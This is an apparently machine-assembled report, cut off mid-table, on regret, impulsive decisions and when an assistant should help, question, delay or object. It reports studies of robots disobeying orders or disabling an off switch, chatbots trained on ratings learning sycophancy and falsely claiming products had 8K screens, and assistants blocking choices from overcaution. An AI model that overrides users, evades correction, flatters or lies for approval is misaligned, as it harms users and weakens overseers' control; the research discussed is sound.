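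The question also changed what people wanted for themselves. Of those who had thought about choices made 20 years earlier, 63 percent said they would take the holiday, compared with 40 percent of those who had thought about yesterday's choices and 38 percent of those who had not thought about regret. In a second experiment, students chose a real lottery prize, either a drugstore voucher or a subscription to an entertainment magazine. After imagining their regret in ten years, 68 percent chose the magazine, compared with 34 to 40 percent in the other three groups.

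Keinan and Kivetz infer that people normally predict short-term regret and overlook long-term regret. Their experiments show that predictions of regret change with the time horizon, but nobody checked ten years later whether the students regretted their prizes. An assistant might get different answers to "Will you regret this next week?" and "Will you regret this when you are eighty?", and either question could influence the decision.

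### Coming to terms with a choice, or becoming someone else

The absence of regret can mislead a learner too. According to Richardson and Gilovich, earlier research found that people make more changes in their lives to deal with regretted actions than with regretted inactions. When they can't change anything, they also do more psychological work to come to terms with regretted actions. Someone who can't get their old job back may dwell on its faults until leaving seems wise. A learner that treated the resulting lack of regret as proof of a good decision would be most confident about the choices that people were least able to undo.

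The person's values may also have changed since the choice. Suppose someone who loved being close to their family moves abroad, grows used to solitude and has no regrets ten years later. They may have discovered that they never needed their family nearby, or the move may have made them stop caring about that closeness. In the second case, the move could have been a mistake by the values they had when they left. The same doubt applies to regret, since someone who learns to love family life at forty may regret a departure that suited them at twenty-five.

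According to a comment on *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought*, saying that people learn their values implies that there is a fact to learn and that their desires get closer to it over time. Desires can also change without approaching anything. A machine could look for convergence by asking a person about their desires repeatedly, but someone who has slowly got used to their situation will also give increasingly stable answers.

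### Levitt's coin tosses

The economist Steven Levitt found a way to compare major choices without relying on regret. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website that invited people struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. The study collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. Levitt asked participants two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were.

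Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change, such as quitting or ending a relationship, were about 1 point happier on a 10-point scale than those who had not. But people who make changes may differ from people who don't. The coin helps because chance alone decided who got heads. For important decisions, heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to change, and Levitt's estimates imply that the heads group ended up about 0.24 points happier. If the coin affected happiness only by leading some people to change, those people must account for the whole difference:

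0.24 / 0.11 ≈ 2.2 points

Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. If so, a learner that looked for mistakes only among sudden changes would miss many people whose mistake was not making a change.

For quitting a job, the estimated gain was 5.2 points, but the coin changed the quitting rate by only 7 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7, though no one can gain more than 9 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The result suggests that quitting helped these people, but it doesn't show how much.

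The two-month survey also asked two questions close to regret: whether people had made the correct decision, and whether they would make the same one again if they could go back. With "yes" counted as 1, "no" as 0 and other answers as 0.5, the averages for important decisions were 0.63 for the first question and 0.89 for the second. Across all decisions, the correlation between the two answers was only 0.28. A learner would find many more mistakes by asking "Was it correct?" than by asking "Would you do it again?", even on the same day. Saying that the decision was correct had a correlation of only 0.10 with happiness four months later.

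After two months, people whom the coin toss had swayed towards a change were more likely to say their decision was correct, although their happiness had not clearly improved. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people regret actions first and inactions later, but the rule might still hold in the first week.

The experiment offers little evidence about someone who "just knew", because Levitt recruited people who could not decide. He found them mostly through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. The estimate applies only to those undecided enough to let a coin sway them. Levitt also used happiness to measure whether a choice was good, which the person choosing may not do, and the estimate covers only six months, though the change might last a lifetime.

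All the outcomes were self-reported, and only 8,159 people completed the six-month survey, partly because the study ended before others were due to receive it. People who had made a change might also have convinced themselves they were happier to avoid feeling regret. In the working paper, Levitt (2016) checked this by asking friends and relatives. Across all decisions, they rated people who had made a change 0.64 points happier after six months than people who had not, almost exactly the same difference as in people's own ratings. This is reassuring, though people who had convinced themselves they were happier may also have convinced their friends and relatives.

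### Which regrets should a learner count?

How much a regret should change the learner's mind depends on how much more often people regret mistakes than sound choices:

odds of a mistake after hearing the regret = odds before × (share of mistakes regretted / share of sound choices regretted)

In the example of 200 resignations, people regretted 80 percent of the careless decisions and 20 percent of the careful ones, a ratio of 4. If the learner had put the chance of a mistake at 10 percent, a report of regret would raise it to 31 percent. Suppose instead that the learner asks after a week, when homesickness causes regret in half of the people in each group who would not otherwise regret leaving. The shares become 90 and 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a report of regret should raise the estimate only to 14 percent.

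Regrets about facts that the person could have known at the time deserve more weight. "I should have phoned my friend before I resigned" identifies an available check that would have mattered, whereas "I wish the company abroad had not gone bankrupt" may only describe bad luck. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets* offers some support for this distinction, since people tended to regret decisions less when they felt the decisions were better justified. But participants judged the justification in hindsight, and people may find a choice easier to justify if it turned out well.

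The regret should also be stable. If the person mentions the phone call after a week, a year and five years, passing homesickness is a poor explanation. Stability isn't enough, because a run of bad luck can make a regret last for decades. The learner also shouldn't count the three answers as independent evidence, since the person may be repeating a story they settled on in the first week.

Suppose 10 percent of choices are mistakes, and 40 percent of mistakes but only 2 percent of sound choices lead to stable regret about a fact the person could have known. Such regret would then raise the chance that a choice was a mistake from 10 percent to 69 percent, while its absence would lower the chance only to about 6 percent. Nobody has measured the actual percentages.

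A regret of this kind usually reveals more about a person's beliefs than their goals. Someone who wishes they had phoned the friend may still want to live abroad just as much.

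## When should an assistant help, ask, delay or object?

An assistant should help with most sudden choices. It should ask, delay or object when a mistake would seriously harm the person and stepping in has a good chance of preventing it. Here a mistake is a choice the person would reject once they were calm and knew the relevant facts.

An assistant can fail by questioning a choice the person stands by or by helping with one they would reject. An assistant that questions every choice misses few mistakes but annoys many people who knew what they wanted.

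### Comparing the costs

Suppose every choice is either authentic or a mistake. Let p be the chance that it is a mistake, L the loss from helping with a mistake, G the loss from blocking an authentic choice, and c the loss from asking, such as the person's time and irritation. The expected loss is p · L from helping and (1 − p) · G from blocking. If the answer always reveals which kind of choice it is, the loss from asking is only c.

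Real questions miss some mistakes and put off some people who should have gone ahead. If a question catches a share d of mistakes and deters a share f of authentic choices, asking costs

c + p · (1 − d) · L + (1 − p) · f · G

The table uses p = 0.2, G = 20 and c = 2. The weak question catches 30 percent of mistakes and deters 10 percent of authentic choices.

| | Help | Block | Ask, perfect answer | Ask, weak question |
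|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly mistake (L = 50) | 10 | 16 | 2 | 10.6 |
| Cheap mistake (L = 5) | 1 | 16 | 2 | 4.3 |

When a mistake would be serious, asking a perfect question is by far the best option, but asking a weak one is slightly worse than just helping. Even a perfect question isn't worth asking if the mistake would be minor.

An assistant can't work out p from behaviour alone, so its estimate will always depend on someone's normative assumptions. The accuracy of that estimate matters less when the assistant can ask a good question. With L at 50, asking a perfect question is the best option whenever p is between 4 and 90 percent, so the assistant can be badly wrong about p and still be right to ask. Asking the weak question is best only when p is between about 24 and 30 percent.

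L depends heavily on whether the person can undo the choice. If the employer lets people withdraw a resignation within a week, L may be close to 5. If the job will go to someone else tomorrow, it may be 50 or more. The same is true of G. Holding the letter overnight usually does very little harm to an authentic leaver, but if an offer abroad expires at midnight, the delay amounts to blocking the letter.

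G may also be larger than it looks. Levitt's coin-toss study suggests that people who can't decide about a major change are often too cautious, so an assistant's question could do real harm if it makes someone put off leaving for another five years.

### Questions that an impulse can answer

Asking "Are you sure?" works poorly while someone is still angry, because the anger that led them to resign can also lead them to say yes. If people making a mistake say yes as often as people making an authentic choice, d equals f, and asking only blocks some letters at random. The expected loss from asking is then c plus an average of the losses from helping and blocking, so it can't be lower than the smaller of those two losses.

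A useful question has an answer that depends on something besides the person's mood. For example, "Has your friend confirmed the job in writing?" is useful because being angry doesn't change whether the offer has been confirmed. Asking again the next morning can also work, since the anger may have passed. Asking for reasons is less promising, because people can easily invent them.

### Why an uncertain assistant should let the person decide

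*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar problem. A robot is designed to serve a person, who can switch it off, but it is unsure whether some action would be good for them. The action is worth U to the person, and U may be negative. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

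Suppose an assistant could send the resignation letter, which has an 80 percent chance of being worth 20 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −50. Sending it immediately is worth 16 − 10 = 6 on average. Proposing it first is worth 16 on average if the person always decides correctly, because they will stop the letter exactly when it would hurt them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, however confident it is, and gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it causing harm.

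People make errors, so the researchers also consider a noisily rational person, who lets the action go ahead with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/n))

where a larger n means more errors. If n is 20, proposing the letter is still worth about 5 more than sending it. If n is 100, the person stops a good letter 45 percent of the time and approves a bad one 38 percent of the time, and proposing it is worth about 1 less than sending it.

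When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² · E[g′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here g(U) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, g′ is its slope, and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's decisions respond more strongly to what is good for them. The second is the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car is certain about what it should do and the toddler's decisions hardly depend on whether it is driving well.

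A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Two of the model's assumptions fit the resignation badly. Its noisy person rarely errs when the stakes are high, but an angry employee might approve the letter whatever the consequences. The assistant would then learn nothing by asking for approval. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision, whereas an assistant may have years of someone's messages to learn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

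### When overriding is worse than obeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that, like the assistant, has already been given an order. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then does whatever those preferences favour, even if this means disobeying.

If the robot has the right model of the person, this policy does at least as well on average as always obeying. Obeying every order is the best policy only if the person never gives a wrong one. In the long run, the robot gains most from disobeying people who make many errors, but their orders reveal less about what they want, so the gains take longer to appear.

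The robot can do worse than an obedient one when its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant describes jobs only by pay and security, and someone asks for help moving to a part-time post that falls between a full-time job and no job on both. However the assistant weighs pay and security, it will rate either the full-time job or no job at least as good as the part-time post. It will never see the part-time post as the single best choice, although the person may want it for the free time. Milli and colleagues call orders like this "dominated", and their robot never follows them.

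In simulations where the true preferences depended on ten features, robots whose models left out some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether adventure or solitude matters to people should therefore include both in the model.

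How the robot estimates preferences also affects whether it obeys. One method, maximum likelihood, picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable and ignores any earlier beliefs about what people usually want. A robot using it follows a person's first order if any robot that infers preferences from orders would. Such an assistant would probably send a new user's first resignation letter, even if its designer believed that almost everyone prefers a secure job. The robot also acts the same way even if it misjudges how noisy the person's orders are. The theoretically optimal method, which does use earlier beliefs, has neither advantage.

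Milli and colleagues describe how a robot can detect a bad model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had that order come first. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. An assistant could apply a similar check to everyday requests. If it can't make sense of how someone spends their weekends, it should be reluctant to overrule them about their career.

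However, all the people in these simulations were noisily rational, meaning their errors were random. If real errors are systematic, as in a fit of temper, there is no longer a guarantee that disobeying helps.

### Waiting before choosing

If the assistant can't tell whether a choice is a mistake, it could suggest waiting and then let the person decide again. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested whether waiting changes decisions. They paid 122 online workers to count the zeros in tables of numbers. The workers could do 40 of these tasks in one hour or put some off until the next, but putting them off usually meant doing more in total. At the steepest rate, a worker who put off all 40 tasks had to do 60.

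| What workers did | Tasks put in the earlier hour, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Saw the options and chose at once | 30.4 |
| Saw the options, waited an hour, then chose | 35.4 |
| Saw the options and chose at once, for work starting an hour later | 31.6 |
| Waited an hour, then saw the options and chose | 29.1 |

Only the workers who waited after seeing the options chose very differently. In this group, 73 percent did all their tasks in the earlier hour, compared with 46 percent of those who chose at once. A laboratory version with 72 people, who could not use phones or talk to each other, produced a similar effect of 14 percent. Waiting did not improve their scores on puzzles they had not seen beforehand, so it probably made people think about the particular choice rather than become more careful in general.

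The researchers also worked with a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon worth one bag of flour on the first day and one more bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon immediately, 25 percent took the single bag, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait a day before they could take it. Some of this difference may be because the first group was already in the shop, while the second had to come back.

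Fudenberg and Levine's model implied that asking someone tonight whether to send the letter tomorrow would help more than holding it overnight. But choosing ahead of time barely changed what the workers did, while waiting changed it considerably, even though the work was about to start when they chose.

An assistant that suggests waiting should therefore first set out the notice period, the savings and the visa rules, to give the person something to think about. But the task in the experiments, counting zeros, doesn't make people angry, so the results may not apply to decisions made in anger. The experiments also measured patience, and if the rewards of leaving come late, a night's thought might make someone more willing to leave.

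### Cooling-off rights

The law often lets people reverse a choice instead of making them wait before choosing. To protect buyers from high-pressure selling, US law gives them three days to cancel many contracts signed at home, but few cancel. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses that had to offer such a right. Of the 155 that said they gave customers written notice of it, 35 percent said that buyers never cancelled, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. These figures are the businesses' own reports, and only about one in ten of those he contacted took part. But in a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none of those who had made a purchase covered by the rule reported using it to cancel.

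Low use of the right to cancel might mean that few people regret their purchases within three days. In the 1981 survey, 82 percent of buyers received their goods only after the period had ended, and very few were unhappy before then. Sovern adds in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that businesses may offer better deals because they know customers can cancel. He also thinks the right might do no good.

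How people learn about their right to cancel affects whether they use it. Among businesses that gave only written notice, 53 percent said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those that also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because raising it might "induce a cancellation".

Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports an experiment in which people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was subjectively better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

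If an assistant sends the resignation letter and tells the person they have until Friday to withdraw it, few people will therefore probably do so, even among those who made a mistake. Holding the letter until the person confirms it in the morning would probably catch more mistakes, but it would also stop some authentic resignations, because people can forget to confirm or lose their nerve. Cooling-off periods also seem to add little when a decision has already taken a long time. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that consumers rarely use them in industries where a long time passes before they sign. Waiting one more night would similarly do little for someone who has been planning to leave for years.

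### Handgun waiting periods

The strongest evidence that a delay can prevent terrible mistakes comes from American laws that make people wait before they receive a handgun. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states as their laws changed after 1970 and found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports that this amounts to about 750 fewer homicides a year, and that the study also found up to 11 percent fewer gun suicides.

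Later work supports the effect on suicide. Hussain Hadah and co-authors estimate that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides by 12 percent, and they find no sign that people turned to other methods. In *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (2026), Powell studied Wisconsin, which repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015. He estimates that the repeal increased handgun suicides by about 30 percent over the next four years. This estimate is less certain because only a few states were useful comparisons and the result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

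According to Public Health Law Research, reviewers in 2005 found insufficient evidence on waiting periods for gun purchases. Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes* reports that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, now see "moderate evidence" that these laws reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. The wait also gives police time to check buyers, so cooling tempers may not explain the whole effect on homicide.

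We can't assume these effects would be the same size for resignations, but the decision rule shows why the same delay could be right in one case and wrong in another. Suppose a delay catches 12 percent of mistakes. If one choice in 1,000 is a mistake and the loss is 50,000, the delay saves an average of 0.001 × 0.12 × 50,000 = 6 per choice, which is well worth a small inconvenience to everyone it doesn't help. For the resignation, where the chance of a mistake is 0.2 and the loss is 50, it saves only 1.2.

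An assistant also has less power to delay people than a law does. If it holds someone's letter, they can send a two-line email themselves. If they did not agree to the hold, the main effect may be that they stop using the assistant for important things, so it can't point out the notice period next time.

### The right to make unwise decisions

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out when other people may decide for an adult. They must assume that the person has the capacity to decide unless someone establishes otherwise, and they must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity.

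A person lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it long enough to decide, weighing it, or communicating the decision. Because the test concerns what a person is able to do, someone who can weigh the risks of moving abroad keeps the right to decide even if the only explanation they ever give is "I just knew."

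Weighing information is the part that strong emotion could most plausibly affect. A furious employee might know exactly how long their savings would last and still be unable to give that fact any weight. But ordinary anger is not usually an impairment of the mind in the legal sense, and an assistant cannot assess such an impairment from a few typed messages.

The Act and the decision rule can conflict. If p is 0.6, L is 50 and G is 20, the expected loss is 30 from helping and 8 from blocking, so blocking the letter is better under the rule. Under the Act, an adult with capacity may resign even if a mistake is likely and the loss would be large. Capacity gives the adult the right to decide, but it doesn't show that the choice is authentic, or even that it isn't a mistake.

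An assistant could adopt the duty to help people decide. It could explain the visa rules in plain language, or work out how many months the savings would cover. This makes a person better able to choose and leaves the choice with them.

### Autonomy and soft paternalism

People who put autonomy first have two main arguments. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone who would overrule them. This argument is about p and L, so an assistant with enough evidence could in principle answer it. The other argument is that running one's own life matters in itself, so overruling someone wrongs them even if they were about to make a mistake.

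The decision rule does not account for this wrong. A designer could add a penalty H for every blocked choice, whether authentic or mistaken. In the example where p is 0.6, the total penalty for blocking would then be 8 + H, and blocking would be worse than helping if H were above 22. But some defenders of autonomy would reject the calculation, because a large enough L could always outweigh H.

Soft paternalists accept that people may voluntarily harm themselves, but point out that some choices aren't voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Someone may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg extended this to allow interfering temporarily to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. On this view, an assistant may hold the letter briefly to check that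 the person knows the friend's job offer has fallen through, but must send it if they still want to leave.

It is hard to decide how much anger, haste or ignorance makes a choice involuntary. If any amount is enough, almost no choice is voluntary, and the assistant would be allowed to interfere with nearly all of them. An assistant used by millions of people would also apply the same threshold to everyone, so if it were too cautious, it could discourage people across a whole population from leaving jobs, far more than an overly cautious friend could hold back.

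A cooling-off period is one possible compromise. Sovern records that the British committee whose 1962 report led to the country's cooling-off law found the idea of restricting adults' freedom to bargain on the spot "novel and not inherently attractive". It proposed a cooling-off period anyway because it thought buyers needed protection from unscrupulous salesmen. By the same reasoning, an assistant has more cause to intervene when someone else is applying pressure. If a manager is standing over the employee and demanding a resignation by five o'clock, suggesting a wait protects the employee's autonomy.

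The assistant can also compromise by objecting once and then helping. It says that it thinks leaving without savings is risky, then sends the letter if the person still wants it sent. This respects their right to decide, but the objection can still influence them. Benjamin Enke and co-authors found that people who were unsure about a choice between earlier and later rewards were much more likely to follow expert advice. An objection will therefore tend to sway people who are in doubt, but doubt doesn't reliably indicate a mistake, and the objection may do little for someone who is furious and certain.

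### Norms for an assistant's role

The decision rule requires the assistant to estimate what the person really wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, because preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. They propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. A general-purpose assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy the preferences it inferred.

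People already rely on such standards. A good travel agent mentions that the visa takes six weeks and then books the ticket, without trying to work out what the customer truly wants. A good secretary might ask, "Shall I send this now or first thing tomorrow?" and accept either answer. A close friend can say, "You always do this after you've seen your father", which would be intrusive from a travel agent.

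Role-based standards have a practical advantage over inferred preferences, because people can know them in advance. Someone who knows that their assistant will raise a serious concern once and then do as they ask can plan around this. They can also change the arrangement, for instance by telling the assistant on a calm day to hold any resignation letter overnight. They could hardly plan around or change a hidden estimate that they were 60 percent likely to be wrong.

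But a general-purpose assistant may be secretary, travel agent and confidant in one conversation, and these roles call for different responses to the same letter. Negotiating the standards would also reopen the dispute between autonomy and soft paternalism, because the negotiators would have to agree on how much an assistant may interfere. AI companies have begun writing instructions of this kind for their own assistants, so for now they settle much of that dispute themselves.

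Even a clear standard leaves some judgement to the assistant. To follow "Raise serious concerns once", it has to recognise a serious concern, which depends on how likely a mistake is (p) and how much harm it would do (L). The assistant would still need rough estimates of both, but only to decide whether to speak up. If it got them wrong, the person would usually hear one unwanted remark or miss one warning.

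## What do systems learn when they are trained on momentary choices?

Systems trained on people's momentary choices learn to elicit more of those choices, whether or not people stand by them later. In this report, a mistake is a choice that conflicts with what the person says they want when they have time to think. An assistant may learn to praise a user's decision to resign when it should raise a serious concern, because praise gets better ratings at the time. Recommender systems, which decide what people see on social media and video platforms, have been learning from momentary choices the longest.

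### A model of scrolling

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a hypothetical platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

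Their model, like the dual-self models in economics, divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item at a time, such as a post or a video. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

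Let v be the average value of an item while the reflective self is interested, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

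welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and avoids the platform if its welfare would be negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

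If sessions grow from 5 items to 9, the platform can't tell from their length whether welfare has risen to 9 or fallen to 1. If it assumes welfare has risen and keeps making the content harder to stop, sessions will peak at 10 items, when p is 5/6 and welfare has fallen to zero. After that, the user abruptly quits the platform, despite having seemed more satisfied than ever.

Checking whether people come back would help only a little, since the user returns both when welfare is 9 and when it is 1.

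Content that is hard to stop watching can be good for people. Suppose that raising p to 0.5 also raises the value of each item from 2 to 2.4, because the reflective self enjoys gripping videos too. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in such cases, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge. A platform therefore needs to know what kind of content it has, because a blanket rule against tempting content would sometimes make people worse off.

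The model's conclusion that welfare falls depends on whose preferences define welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues state openly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They also assume that nothing has any value once the reflective self has had enough. If someone whose reflective self wanted only one video about sailing watched nine and discovered a lasting passion, the model would count the time spent on the other eight as wasted.

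### Can users teach the algorithm what they want?

A user who knows that the algorithm is learning from them could ignore tempting content on purpose. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead such a user has to plan. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximize how long the user engages, and it tries to infer the user's type.

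Suppose a user values calm music at 10 per recommendation and a favourite but distracting singer at 9, and the singer keeps them listening for longer. If many other users really do prefer the singer, the algorithm will recommend the singer by default. Refusing costs the user 9 now and gains them only 1 on each later recommendation. The refusal pays off if the user's planning horizon, in recommendations, is longer than

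value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item) = 10/(10 − 9) = 10

A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns that they wanted calm music. The closer the two options are in value, the further ahead the user must look. If the singer were worth 9.5, the horizon would have to exceed 20.

Shirali also finds that letting users send a signal that puts a small burden on them can make this easier. Suppose the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, and the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does. The required horizon falls from 10 to 6, because the user can now tell the algorithm what they want through the button as well as through what they listen to, and so doesn't have to give up the tempting item completely.

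These theoretical results assume that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. A person who resigns in a moment of anger is unlikely to be planning ten conversations ahead to influence what their assistant learns about them.

### What people say they want from a feed

Field evidence shows that engagement and stated preferences diverge, though not always by much. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like these.

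Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger and more hostility to political opponents. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform, so a learner that relied on time spent would have counted this as giving people what they wanted.

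Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. People's considered answers can therefore be biased too. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. With more tweets to choose from, a real platform might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

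People can also describe the gap themselves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When participants designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable news and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study excluded people without this gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. Because participants were designing for someone else, they may also have chosen what they thought was respectable instead of what they would enjoy.

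Two other studies tried to use people's stated wishes to shape what they see. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted and generated feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48 percent of the time and the baseline 29 percent. When people instead set up their feeds through a structured form, the result was close to even, at 33 against 28 percent, so the method of asking people what they want may matter as much as asking at all.

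In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) ran a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted people to choose actively which news they followed. The interface brought their news closer to their stated preferences and made it persistently less partisan. This suggests that their news had differed from those preferences partly because they had never got round to changing what they followed. A learner that inferred a preference from years of unchanged settings would make the same error as one that inferred a love of security from years in a job the person had never really chosen.

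### How ratings can teach an assistant to endorse impulses

A chatbot trained on human feedback learns from a different momentary choice, a person's judgement of its answer. Suppose the person who wants to resign sees two replies. Both attach the letter, but one says that trusting their instincts is brave, while the other asks whether the friend's job offer is confirmed. If 70 percent of people in this position prefer the first reply, the reward model, which predicts people's ratings, will score it higher. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher score. Unless something else limits this effect, the chatbot will learn to give the flattering reply almost every time, even though 30 percent of people preferred the question.

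People rate the answer before anyone knows how the resignation turns out, and an angry person may reward agreement with their anger. Even a calm rater might prefer the warmer answer. A system trained on these ratings can learn to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged "impulsive actions". The company began withdrawing it within days.

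The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the buttons, so their exact contribution is unknown.

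Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that had helped to cause it.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. It promised to change the model's training and standing instructions. Personalisation could help people who want blunter advice, but it could also worsen sycophancy if the assistant learned each person's preferred style from the same ratings.

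Later experiments suggest that flattery affects what people intend to do. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on those ratings would reinforce the flattery. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show whether people later acted differently or came to regret it.

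### Asking for ratings after the consequences

One remedy is to ask people to rate advice only after they know its consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences, a method called hindsight simulation.

Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each chatbot could see the full details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the service. In ordinary training, the rating came straight after the conversation. With hindsight simulation, the larger model first simulated whether the purchase met the customer's needs, then gave its rating.

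Under ordinary training, the ratings rose while the customers' outcomes got worse. For example, one chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did. The customer was pleased with the answer only until the television arrived. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the products had an 8K screen.

Even an imperfect simulation can remove the reward for lying. The chatbot can change what a customer expects by exaggerating, but the simulated outcome of a given purchase stays the same because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product.

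Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 immediately, then again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret. Outcomes scored −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
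|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
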